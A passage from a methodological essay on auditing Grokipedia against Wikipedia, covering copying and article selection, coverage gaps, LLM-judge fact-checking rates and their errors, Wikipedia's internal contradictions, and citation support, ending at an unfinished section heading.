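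Only 34% of their pairs were close, whereas 56% of all articles had the footer. The choice of articles probably explains much of this difference, because heavily edited articles are often contentious, and Grok rewrote contentious articles more often. Triedman and Mantzarlis found no footer on 93.1% of 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, compared with 44% of all articles. Their paper mistakenly compares the 93.1% with 56%, the share of all articles that had the footer. Mean similarity was 0.73 for the controversial articles and 0.82 for the others.

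Grok also tended to rewrite Wikipedia's best articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis used a Wikimedia Foundation model to predict the quality grades of a random sample of 30,000 articles. Those in the top grades were much more likely to lack the footer, while short and undeveloped ones usually had it. Articles on biography, history, politics and religion were mostly rewritten, while those on biology, computing and sport were mostly adapted. An audit of only the rewritten articles therefore compares Grok with Wikipedia's strongest work, while an audit of all articles includes many weak ones that the two encyclopedias share.

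Similarity was highest in the introduction and fell steadily through the article. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) found the same decline in a much smaller set of articles on controversial topics. Auditors who read only introductions will overestimate how much Grok copied.

Two articles can tell the same story in different words. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used software to extract who did what to whom from 395 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Largely the same people and organisations were central in both encyclopedias, and more than 75% of the actors they examined had nearly the same balance of supportive and hostile relations in each. This is weaker evidence of copying than shared phrases are, since two independent and accurate accounts of an election would also feature the same candidates.

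These copying figures all come from Grokipedia's first weeks. Batzdorfer and Tölkes found the footer on 174 city articles in version 0.1 and on none in version 0.2. The articles that lost it had also moved further from Wikipedia than those that never had one, which suggests that Grok rewrote them rather than only removing the footer. In tests between January and March 2026, Saeed and Razniewski found that 0.079 of three-word sequences overlapped, compared with Yasseri and Mohammadi's 0.373. The drop is consistent with less copying in later versions, though differences in article selection and text cleaning could also have lowered the figure.

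### Which articles xAI selected

At launch, Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the Wikipedia versions of those articles received over 4.9 billion views in October 2025, or about 69% of the site's total. Grokipedia's coverage of Wikipedia's subjects was therefore much higher when weighted by page views than when every article counted equally.

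Hadad and colleagues sorted Wikipedia's articles into four levels each for page views, references, recent edits and recent reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor affected an article's chance of appearing in Grokipedia while the others stayed the same. The chance rose from 0.5% for articles with few views to 83% for those with very many. Frequent reverts also raised the chance, while references mattered less.

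For rewriting, the strongest predictor was instead the number of references, followed by signs of editing and dispute. Grok was less likely to rewrite popular articles than otherwise similar ones. But Hadad and colleagues measured only whether xAI labelled an article as adapted. They counted any article without the footer as rewritten, so the Mejia article would count as rewritten and a heavily edited article with a footer would count as unchanged. The link between disputes and rewriting is better supported than the others because Triedman and Mantzarlis also found it in the texts themselves.

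Hadad and colleagues found that about 5% of the pages in Grokipedia's own list contained only a message saying the page didn't exist yet. A site's published article count can therefore overstate its coverage.

The articles Grokipedia launched with no longer represent its coverage. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia surges to 5.6M articles, almost 79% of English Wikipedia* gives 5,615,201 articles for Grokipedia and 7,119,376 for Wikipedia. The percentage in the title compares these totals and doesn't show how many subjects the two encyclopedias share.

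### Subjects, facts and prominence

"Coverage" can mean that an encyclopedia has an article on a subject, that the article contains a particular fact, or that readers can easily find that fact. An encyclopedia can do well on one of these and badly on another.

To measure coverage of subjects, an auditor can't use matched pairs and needs a list that neither encyclopedia supplied.

Measuring coverage of facts also requires an outside standard, such as the two pharmacology textbooks that Kräenbring and colleagues used to assess drug articles. Without one, an auditor can extract the atomic claims from both articles in a pair and count the claims in each that are missing from the other. Length is a poor substitute, since repetition adds words but no facts. Similarity scores aren't much better, because a missing sentence about a criminal conviction lowers them no more than a missing sentence about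 a hobby.

Prominence is how much attention an article draws to a fact. An auditor can record whether the fact appears in the introduction, how far into the article it first appears, and what share of the article's words cover it. The distance is best expressed as a percentage of the article's length, so that short and long articles can be compared. Appearing in the introduction probably matters most, because many readers stop there.

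Triedman and Mantzarlis give two examples from the introductions to articles about politicians. Wikipedia's introduction to Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said he had been Director of Public Prosecutions and had led the Labour Party to a landslide in 2024. Grokipedia's added that critics had faulted his record on prosecuting child sexual exploitation, and that Labour had won with a "modest" 33.7% of the vote. Grokipedia's introduction to the US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state".

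These additions could all pass a claim-by-claim check, but whether they belong in an introduction depends on how much weight reliable sources give them. Leaving out a major controversy also makes an introduction unbalanced. Triedman and Mantzarlis didn't measure that weight. They also picked articles that differed greatly from Wikipedia's, and they say their impression that Grok makes controversies more prominent is anecdotal.

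Hadad and colleagues examined introductions more systematically, using a language model to classify each sentence in 374 pairs for praise and for emphasis on conflict. They then calculated the share of each kind of sentence in each introduction. Articles that ranked high for these shares on Wikipedia tended to rank high on Grokipedia too, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The largest departures from this pattern were among articles on US politics. The correlations can't rule out a general shift, because the ranking would be unchanged if Grok had made every introduction more critical by the same amount.

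### Wikipedia's own gaps

Nearly all of Grokipedia's first articles had the same titles as Wikipedia articles, so it could do little to fill the gaps in Wikipedia's choice of subjects. The best-documented gap is in coverage of women. On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, up from 15.53% in October 2014, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that creates articles about women.

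It is less clear what share of an encyclopedia's biographies should be about women. Women have had fewer opportunities to become famous for most of recorded history, so an encyclopedia could have fewer articles on them without its editors being unfair. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) tried to estimate the right share from lists of essential subjects that Wikipedia editors maintain. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on one short list and 16.8% of the 14,645 on the longest. Koren reasoned that the share should keep rising as an encyclopedia admits less famous people, and would reach about half if it included everyone who has ever lived. For an encyclopedia with as many biographies as Wikipedia, the estimated share was a little over 25%.

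Koren calls the exercise rather pseudo-scientific. Another weakness is that the lists come from Wikipedia's own editors. If they overlook important women, the estimate will be too low, and Wikipedia will seem closer to the target than it is.

Comparing people with similar careers gives a better test. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* cites research in which women and people of color were less likely to have articles than white men of similar notability. The gap varies by field. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that it has reversed in biology, while earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found male academics about twice as likely to have a biography. Volunteers have worked on this gap for years, so the older figures may no longer hold in those fields either.

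The most recent figures on geographic coverage are for Wikidata, the database of structured facts that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts alongside Wikipedia. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that people with nationalities from the Global South had 0.27 times their expected share of entries, while those from Western Europe and North America had 5.50 times their expected share. For women from outside those two regions, the ratio was 0.11. Wikidata also includes people who have no English Wikipedia article, so these ratios can't be applied directly to Wikipedia. If the expected shares are based only on population, the ratios reflect both editors' neglect and differences in how much anyone has published about people in each region.

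### When a missing article is a fault

Wikipedia has a public test, called notability, for whether a subject should have an article. Broadly, independent, reliable sources must have covered the subject in some depth. Wikipedia deliberately leaves out subjects that fail this test, so a missing article is a gap only if its subject passes. xAI hasn't explained how it chooses subjects, so an auditor of Grokipedia has to use an outside standard.

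One possible standard is the set of subjects that a language model brings up when it writes freely, as in LLMpedia. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of LLMpedia's million articles at random and found that Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects. For 311 of the other 433, they found usable evidence among 133 vetted websites.

The 311 subjects are candidates for new Wikipedia articles, and someone would have to read the sources to decide which should get one. Wikipedia does not necessarily lack 43% of what it should cover. The researchers looked for separate articles, so they would have missed a subject that Wikipedia covers within a longer one. A usable web page may also mention a subject only briefly, which would not satisfy the notability test.

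The percentage of LLMpedia's subjects that Wikipedia covers also depends on when LLMpedia stops expanding. Wikipedia covered 92% of sampled subjects two links away from Vannevar Bush, LLMpedia's starting subject, but only 51% of those six links away, so a smaller LLMpedia would have made Wikipedia look more complete.

Models also differ in which subjects they cover. When three models each wrote roughly 120,000 articles from the same starting point, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. Wikipedia covered 94% of a sample of those shared subjects, so most of the subjects it lacks were also missing from at least one model's collection.

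A list compiled for another purpose is a fairer standard. Batzdorfer and Tölkes took the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and in Germany from population tables. Wikipedia had articles on all 2,000. In late 2025 they matched Grokipedia articles to 986 of the American cities but only 401 of the German ones. Some of the missing 599 may have existed under other titles, since Grokipedia named its articles inconsistently. The German list also includes towns of about 13,000 people, much smaller than any on the American list, so part of the difference may reflect size rather than country. Comparing towns of equal population would separate the two effects.

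## Accuracy measured claim by claim

Expert review is too slow for an encyclopedia with millions of articles. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one chatbot-written biography of 110 to 155 words. Larger audits therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that checks text in place of a person. Auditors usually split the article into atomic claims, retrieve evidence about its subject, and compare each claim with that evidence.

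### Splitting, retrieving and verifying

Saeed and Razniewski used this procedure on both LLMpedia and Grokipedia, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The judge first reads an article and lists up to ten distinct atomic claims from it.

Splitting sentences into claims badly can distort the results. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum. An earlier method turned it into four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so if it is true, the article gets credit four times for one fact.

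The second step is to retrieve evidence. Saeed and Razniewski's software searches only for the subject's name, so the article can't influence which evidence it finds. Song and colleagues search Google for each claim instead. This finds more evidence on obscure details, but searching for a false claim makes the results more likely to include a page that repeats it.

Saeed and Razniewski check claims against two separate bodies of evidence, which they call tiers. The Wikipedia tier is the full Wikipedia article on the subject. The web tier is up to three pages from sites other than Wikipedia and its mirrors. They gave 133 sites a quality score out of 100, with Britannica at the top, and a page qualifies only if its site scores at least 60. But unlisted sites whose addresses end in .edu, .gov or .org automatically get 70, even though anyone can register a .org address.

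In the last step, the judge gives each claim one of three labels. "Supported" means the evidence states the claim or directly implies it. "Refuted" means a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. Every other claim is labeled "insufficient". For example, if an article dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence dates it to 1850, the claim is labeled "refuted". If the evidence gives only the school's location, the claim is labeled "insufficient".

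FActScore introduced this procedure in 2023, checking biographies against Wikipedia and labeling each claim supported or not supported. In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with a Google search for each fact (*SAGE*, 2025). VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. They defined three outcomes but merged "contradicted" with "inconclusive" after human annotators found only 9 contradicted claims among 320. Saeed and Razniewski kept the two separate. Researchers still use VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with the much stronger GPT-5.

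### The four rates

Suppose the judge checks N claims and labels s of them supported, r refuted and u insufficient. Then:

- true rate = s / N
- false rate = r / N
- unverifiable rate = u / N
- precision = s / (s + r)

Suppose an article about the Holmby shipyard yields ten claims, of which seven are supported, one is refuted and two are unverifiable because the evidence is insufficient. Its true rate is 70%, its false rate 10% and its unverifiable rate 20%. Its precision is 87.5%, because precision counts only the eight claims that were supported or refuted. An article with one supported claim and nine unverifiable ones would have a precision of 100%, so precision can mislead when it is reported without the unverifiable rate.

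Saeed and Razniewski calculate each rate for every article and then average across articles, so the published averages don't always fit the formulas. In their main sample, the average true rate was 68.4% and the average false rate was 1.2%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a precision of 98.3%, but the average precision was 97.1%.

These rates don't measure how much an article covers or how fair it is. When Saeed and Razniewski told models to write from different political standpoints, precision changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. VeriScore accounts for coverage by adding recall (R), which is s / K up to a maximum of 1, where K is the typical number of claims in comparable texts. It combines R with the true rate (T) as 2TR / (T + R). An audit that takes only ten claims from each article can't use this measure properly, because a sample of fixed size doesn't reflect how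 much each article covers.

### What the LLMpedia audit found

Saeed and Razniewski's main sample was the same 1,000 random LLMpedia articles they used to measure Wikipedia's coverage. They relied on web pages where Wikipedia had no article on a subject.

| Subjects | Evidence | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 567 covered by Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
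| 311 not covered by Wikipedia | Web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The remaining 122 subjects had no usable evidence in either tier. If none of their claims count as confirmed, the evidence supported about 57% of the claims across all 1,000 articles.

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%. The two figures measure different things, because every exam question has a known answer, while most of LLMpedia's shortfall consists of claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. Those claims could all be true or all be false, so even if the judge made no mistakes, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68.4% to 98.9%.

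A claim can be unverifiable just because the auditor consulted too little evidence. LLMpedia has an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an academic society. Saeed and Razniewski report that Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left the other six unsettled. The web pages supported five of those six.

The true rate was lower for subjects more links away from Vannevar Bush, LLMpedia's starting point. This distance is a rough measure of how obscure a subject is.

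| Links from Bush | Articles checked | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about remote subjects, and that the available evidence just doesn't cover what the model knows. The steady false rate only weakly supports this. The judge can refute a claim only when the evidence addresses it, so thinner evidence keeps the false rate low even if the model is inventing more. Precision accounts for this by counting only settled claims, and the share of these that were false rose from 1.3% at three links to 3.5% at six. Only about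 100 articles were at six links, so some of the increase may be chance. In a later paper, Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious and accept that the unsettled claims could be either obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

The other two models did worse than GPT-5-mini. On subjects that all three models had written about, the true rate was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. On subjects sampled from each model's own collection, the rates fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5% respectively.

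One of their results is hard to reconcile with the rest. They first tested GPT-5-mini's settings in a trial run of 5,000 articles and checked 500 of them against Wikipedia. The false rate was 4.5%, more than twice the rate at any distance from Bush in the main audit, and the unverifiable rate was only 6.0%. They don't explain the difference. If the judge labelled unsupported claims differently in the trial, the main audit's 1.2% false rate depends heavily on how the judge distinguishes "refuted" from "insufficient".

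### Why invented facts rarely count as false

If auditors never mark a claim false just because reference works don't mention it, they avoid counting true but obscure facts as errors. But they can also miss invented claims, since reference works don't list things that never happened.

Grok apparently made up a Manhattan College award for Adair. Biographies of him are unlikely to state that he didn't win it, so an LLM judge following this rule would label the claim insufficient. The judge would probably give the same label to Grokipedia's claims that Savage wrote articles that don't exist. Adair's other Grokipedia article describes him as managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970. If the judge checked that article against a page about the journalist that never mentions baseball, it could label much of it insufficient too.

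FActScore has the opposite weakness. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the AI search engine Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In 23% of them, no sentence contradicted the claim, but a complete page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. A careful reader would conclude that the claim was probably false, but treating every omission as a sign of error would also penalise true facts that Wikipedia leaves out.

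The false rate in a three-label audit is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all errors. To find out how many unverifiable claims are invented, researchers would have to investigate a random sample of them by hand.

### How well the judge agreed with a person

Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 99 of the judge's verdicts from the Wikipedia tier, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "insufficient" ones. In a check of 30 verdicts from the web tier, agreement was lowest on refuted claims, at 70%.

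They argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator labelled 37 of the 99 claims supported and the judge labelled 33. But this sample deliberately had equal numbers of each label. In the actual audit, the judge labelled 68.4% of claims supported and only 1.2% refuted, so its mistakes on supported claims matter much more. The agreement rates can be applied to the actual proportions:

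- 29/33 of the 68.4% labelled supported is 60.1%.
- At most 2/33 of the 30.5% labelled insufficient is 1.8%.
- At most 6/33 of the 1.2% labelled refuted is 0.2%.

On these figures, the annotator would have labelled at most about 62% of the claims as supported, not 68.4%. Each agreement rate is based on only 33 verdicts, so anything from the low fifties to the high sixties is plausible.

The published figures also contain mistakes. Saeed and Razniewski report that the annotator labelled 24 claims refuted in total, but their figures also show the annotator agreeing with 27 of the judge's "refuted" verdicts, which would make the total at least 27. For the web tier, they report 93.3% agreement on ten "supported" verdicts, which is impossible because agreement on ten verdicts must be a multiple of 10%.

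The annotator may have been wrong in some of these disagreements. When Song and colleagues had three people label the same 50 claims, all three agreed on only 82% of them. Using several annotators for each claim would help separate the judge's errors from the annotators'.

### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski also checked the accuracy of both AI-written encyclopedias on the 1,000 heavily edited subjects from their similarity comparison. They downloaded the Grokipedia articles on 24 February 2026.

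| | LLMpedia, Wikipedia tier | Grokipedia, Wikipedia tier | LLMpedia, web tier | Grokipedia, web tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False rate | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable rate | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Precision | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

LLMpedia did better on every measure in both tiers, which is surprising for a system that couldn't look anything up. But most of its lead in the true rate (5.8 of 6.9 points in the Wikipedia tier and 1.9 of 2.9 in the web tier) comes from having fewer unverifiable claims. Given how much scores vary between articles, each lead also has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the one in the web tier could be mostly chance. LLMpedia's false rate is only about one point lower in each tier, but that difference is unlikely to be chance.

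The Wikipedia tier puts long articles at a disadvantage. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words, LLMpedia's 2,016 and Wikipedia's 4,105. Unless Grokipedia's extra length is all repetition, many of its details can't appear in the Wikipedia article, and the judge would label even the true ones "insufficient". LLMpedia's smaller lead in the web tier fits this explanation.

The limit of ten claims per article probably biases the comparison the other way, in Grokipedia's favour. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's biographies contained about one atomic claim for every 4.5 words. At that density, ten claims would be about 2% of an average LLMpedia article and 0.6% of an average Grokipedia one. Picking the ten claims at random would avoid this bias, but the judge chooses them and may favour prominent facts near the start. Min and colleagues found that every model they tested was less accurate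 later in a text, and Grokipedia's introductions are also the parts closest to Wikipedia. If the judge favours early claims, it skips more of the weaker material in Grokipedia than in LLMpedia.

Because of the limit, the results also don't show how many errors a whole article contains. Grokipedia's rate of false claims was a little over twice LLMpedia's, and its articles were 3.7 times as long. If those rates hold throughout the articles and both encyclopedias make the same number of claims per word, a Grokipedia article contains about eight times as many false claims as an LLMpedia article.

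Saeed and Razniewski built LLMpedia, one of the two systems they compared. Before choosing a configuration, they tested eight with the same judge they used for the comparison, an opportunity xAI didn't have. However, they chose a cheap configuration rather than the most accurate one. They also published their prompts, articles and verdicts, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the comparison with a different judge.

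The choice of subjects probably helped both systems, because models' training data includes a lot about the topics that Wikipedia's editors work on most. LLMpedia's true rate was 86.0% on these subjects and 68.4% on the random sample.

The Grokipedia articles came from version 0.2, before the apparent rewrite in March 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a claim-by-claim audit of the rewritten text or of version 0.3. Adair's count of 32 errors in his own biography is more recent, but it covers a single article. At one claim per 4.5 words, that article would have about 1,250 claims, and a random sample of ten would have only a 23% chance of including any of the 32 errors. Auditing ten claims per article can therefore estimate average accuracy across many articles, but it can't show whether a particular article is reliable.

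### Correcting for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often the judge makes mistakes can estimate what a perfect judge would have found. This takes two figures. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of claims the evidence really supports that the judge labels supported. Specificity (Sp) is the share of all other claims that the judge correctly leaves without that label. If p is the share of claims that the evidence really supports, the judge will report a true rate of

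q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part is the claims it rightly labels supported, and the second is the ones it wrongly labels supported. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, Grokipedia's 79.1% becomes (0.791 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 86%, and LLMpedia's 86.0% becomes 95%. The gap grows from 6.9 points to 8.6.

The correction raises the rates here because the judge rejects more supported claims than it accepts unsupported ones. With a more lenient judge, the correction would lower them. The human check of the Wikipedia tier suggests a sensitivity of roughly 0.97 and a specificity of roughly 0.78, which would give corrected rates of about 76% for Grokipedia and 85% for LLMpedia. The correction can raise or lower both scores depending on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which nobody has measured precisely.

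The gap widens in both examples because they assume the judge is equally accurate on both encyclopedias. Suppose instead that specificity is 0.90 for both, but the judge recognises 98% of supported claims in LLMpedia and only 90% in Grokipedia. The observed rates of 86.0% and 79.1% would both correspond to a real rate of about 86%, and LLMpedia's lead would disappear.

An automated judge can be more accurate for one system than for another. One that Min and colleagues tested came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT, which wrote without web search, but scored Perplexity, which used it, 9.9 points too low. That error is larger than LLMpedia's lead over Grokipedia. Saeed and Razniewski's human check covered only LLMpedia articles, and OpenAI models both wrote LLMpedia and judged it. A similar check on Grokipedia's articles would show whether the judge is equally accurate for both.

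### Can Wikipedia be the answer key?

Checking claims against Wikipedia works best if Wikipedia is correct, complete and consistent. Min and colleagues list consistency as an assumption of FActScore, but found a case in their data where Wikipedia contradicted itself about a film producer's awards.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how common such contradictions are. They took 700 random atomic facts from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed contradictions for 23 of those. They estimate that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in Wikipedia (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may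 have missed some contradictions.

Wikipedia articles sometimes contradict each other, so a judge that reads only one of them can mark a correct claim as refuted. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article dated his birth to February 1902, which would make him 34. Semnani and colleagues checked FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that researchers use to test fact-checking software, and found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported. Other passages also contradicted 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia.

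The 3.3% is the share of facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia, not the share that are false. When two statements conflict, one may be correct, so some of the 23 facts confirmed as contradictory were probably true. The figure also leaves out false statements that conflict with nothing else in Wikipedia. Many of the contradictions are minor. In a larger set of 331 that Semnani and colleagues classified, 23% involved numbers that differed by one, often years.

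Still, these contradictions are common enough to matter when comparing false rates of 0.8% and 1.8%. Using the same answer key for both encyclopedias doesn't remove the problem, because Grokipedia took much of its text from Wikipedia. An error copied from Wikipedia matches the key and is marked as supported, while the correct fact is marked as refuted. Wikipedia's mistakes therefore tend to raise the score of whichever encyclopedia copies more.

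Min and colleagues' comparison of models with people has a similar flaw. They found human-written biographies more accurate than those written by all 12 models, but they took the human ones from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and checked them against Wikipedia.

Gaps in Wikipedia probably affect the results more than its errors do. German Wikipedia's drug articles contained 83.8% of the textbook facts that Kräenbring and colleagues looked for. If a judge used German Wikipedia to check an encyclopedia that reproduced all those facts perfectly, about 16% of the claims would be unverifiable. That is between the rates for LLMpedia (13.3%) and Grokipedia (19.1%) on heavily edited subjects, although popular English Wikipedia articles may have fewer gaps.

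The web tier avoids direct comparison with Wikipedia, but three pages rarely cover everything in a long article. Saeed and Razniewski could have measured the effect of these gaps by running Wikipedia's articles on the same 1,000 subjects through the web tier. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether Grokipedia's 73.4% is worse than Wikipedia's score would be.

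## Whether citations support the text

In claim-by-claim audits, auditors find their own evidence and ignore the article's citations. But a reader who doubts a sentence will usually click on its citation, so auditors also need to check whether the cited source supports the sentence.

### Four tests

Auditors first check that the source exists. A language model can invent a source, or cite a real one with the wrong authors, year or web address. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of AI-written references, treats these as separate failures.

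 The difference matters because a reader can often still find the real work from partly wrong details, but nobody can find an invented one.

Next, auditors try to open the cited source. Some links are dead, and many sources are behind paywalls or exist only in print. Wikipedia allows such sources, so auditors should put the ones they can't open in a separate category instead of marking them as failing to support the text. *GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of web pages written to get AI systems to cite them, also scores access separately from support.

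Auditors then read the cited source to check for citation support, which means that the source contains the information in the sentence. Finally, they look for sentences that need a citation and don't have one. Under Wikipedia's rules, these include quotations and disputed statements but not uncontroversial facts. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both encyclopedias.

An article can pass all four tests and still mislead. *GEO-Flag* points out that someone may have created the source specifically to support the claim.

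### Citation precision and citation recall

Two figures summarize the results:

- citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations checked
- citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that need a citation

Citation precision differs from precision in a claim-by-claim audit, which measures whether the claims themselves are correct. Here is an invented five-sentence paragraph, with what an auditor finds in each source.

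| Sentence | Citations | Content of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Holmby shipyard opened in 1921. | A | A gives the same year |
| 2. It built ferries and fishing boats. | B, C | B mentions only the ferries; C is about another shipyard |
| 3. It closed in 1994. | D | D reports the closure and the year |
| 4. The closure put 300 people out of work. | none | |
| 5. Shipyards build and repair ships. | none | |

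Sentence 5 is common knowledge, so only four sentences need a citation. Sentences 1 and 3 have full support, which makes citation recall 2/4, or 50%. Of the four citations, A and D support their sentences, B supports only half of its sentence, and C doesn't support its sentence. Citation precision is 75% if the auditor counts partial support and 50% if not.

Precision or recall alone can mislead. Deleting citation C would raise precision without making the paragraph any better supported. Attaching ten sources to every sentence would probably raise recall, because one of the ten might support the sentence, but it would lower precision if the rest were irrelevant.

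Counting citations can't replace either measure. *Epistemic Substitution* found that Grokipedia's citations increase roughly in proportion to article length, while Wikipedia's vary more. That pattern doesn't show whether the citations are on the sentences that need them.

### Invented references

The best evidence on invented sources comes from scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which are posted before peer review. Software matched 95.1% of the references by title in two large databases of scholarly work. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched for these on Google Scholar.

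A reference that remains unmatched isn't necessarily invented, since databases have gaps and authors make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references went unmatched before language models became popular, and counted only the increase since then. Suppose the unmatched share rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. They would estimate that 4 in every thousand references are invented, but they couldn't tell which 4 of the 14 unmatched ones those were.

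By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The four collections in the study gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after human review.

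These shares are far lower than the 19.9% to 91.4% that other researchers found when they asked language models directly for references. Many references in the papers never came from a model, and authors presumably caught some of the invented ones. Neither range is a good estimate for Grokipedia, because no human author checks its references and Grok may take its links from real search results.

An auditor could adapt the method to encyclopedias. For Wikipedia, the baseline would be references added before ChatGPT's release, taken from the revision history. Grokipedia did not exist then, so the auditor would have to compare its references with Wikipedia's older ones on the same subjects.

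### Real sources that don't support the text

Most AI citations in recent tests lead to real sources. The more common problem is that the source doesn't fully support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test in which AI systems research unsolved biomedical questions, three models produced 4,649 citations to real sources. An LLM judge rated 37.4% of them as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Counting partial support raises citation precision from 37% to 84%.

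Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a similar problem in Wikipedia. The organization trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. In 2025 it ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half its staff then spent a month reading those articles.

Invented sources were less common than expected, appearing in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning they contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the information wasn't in those sources. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed.

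Wiki Education doesn't explain how many sentences had to fail for staff to fail an article. It also doesn't report the same check on unflagged articles by similar newcomers, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from AI. Pangram flagged nothing written before ChatGPT, which suggests it rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but nobody knows how much AI text it missed.

Wiki Education now asks anyone whose text Pangram flags to quote the passage that supports each claim, and keeps the text off Wikipedia if they can't. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), published six months after the first report, reports that Pangram flags just above 10% of student work, down from a peak in spring 2025. The drop shows that fewer students were submitting detectable AI text, but it isn't evidence that chatbots had become better at citing.

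English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026, with exceptions for translation and minor copyediting. But 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some AI-translated articles contained swapped sources or new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

### PolitiFact's review of Grokipedia

Tuquero found the same fault in Grokipedia in November 2025. Its article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's text but added that her father had died in May 2021. The citation was to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that *Vice* had published in 2017. The source exists and opens, but it can't support the sentence because it predates the reported death by four years. A claim-by-claim audit might miss this, because other evidence could confirm the date.

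Grokipedia's "Monday" article was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker, but it had none of Wikipedia's 22 references. Its article on the "culminating point", a concept from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the right book but the wrong chapter.

PolitiFact didn't report how many articles it had reviewed, so these examples can't give a failure rate. They also come from version 0.1. PolitiFact had to withdraw a mistaken claim that Grokipedia was wrong about the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented.

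Triedman and Mantzarlis left citation support to future work. *Epistemic Substitution* sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type of source but did not test whether they supported the text. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large audit of citation support in Grokipedia.

### The WikiCrow test

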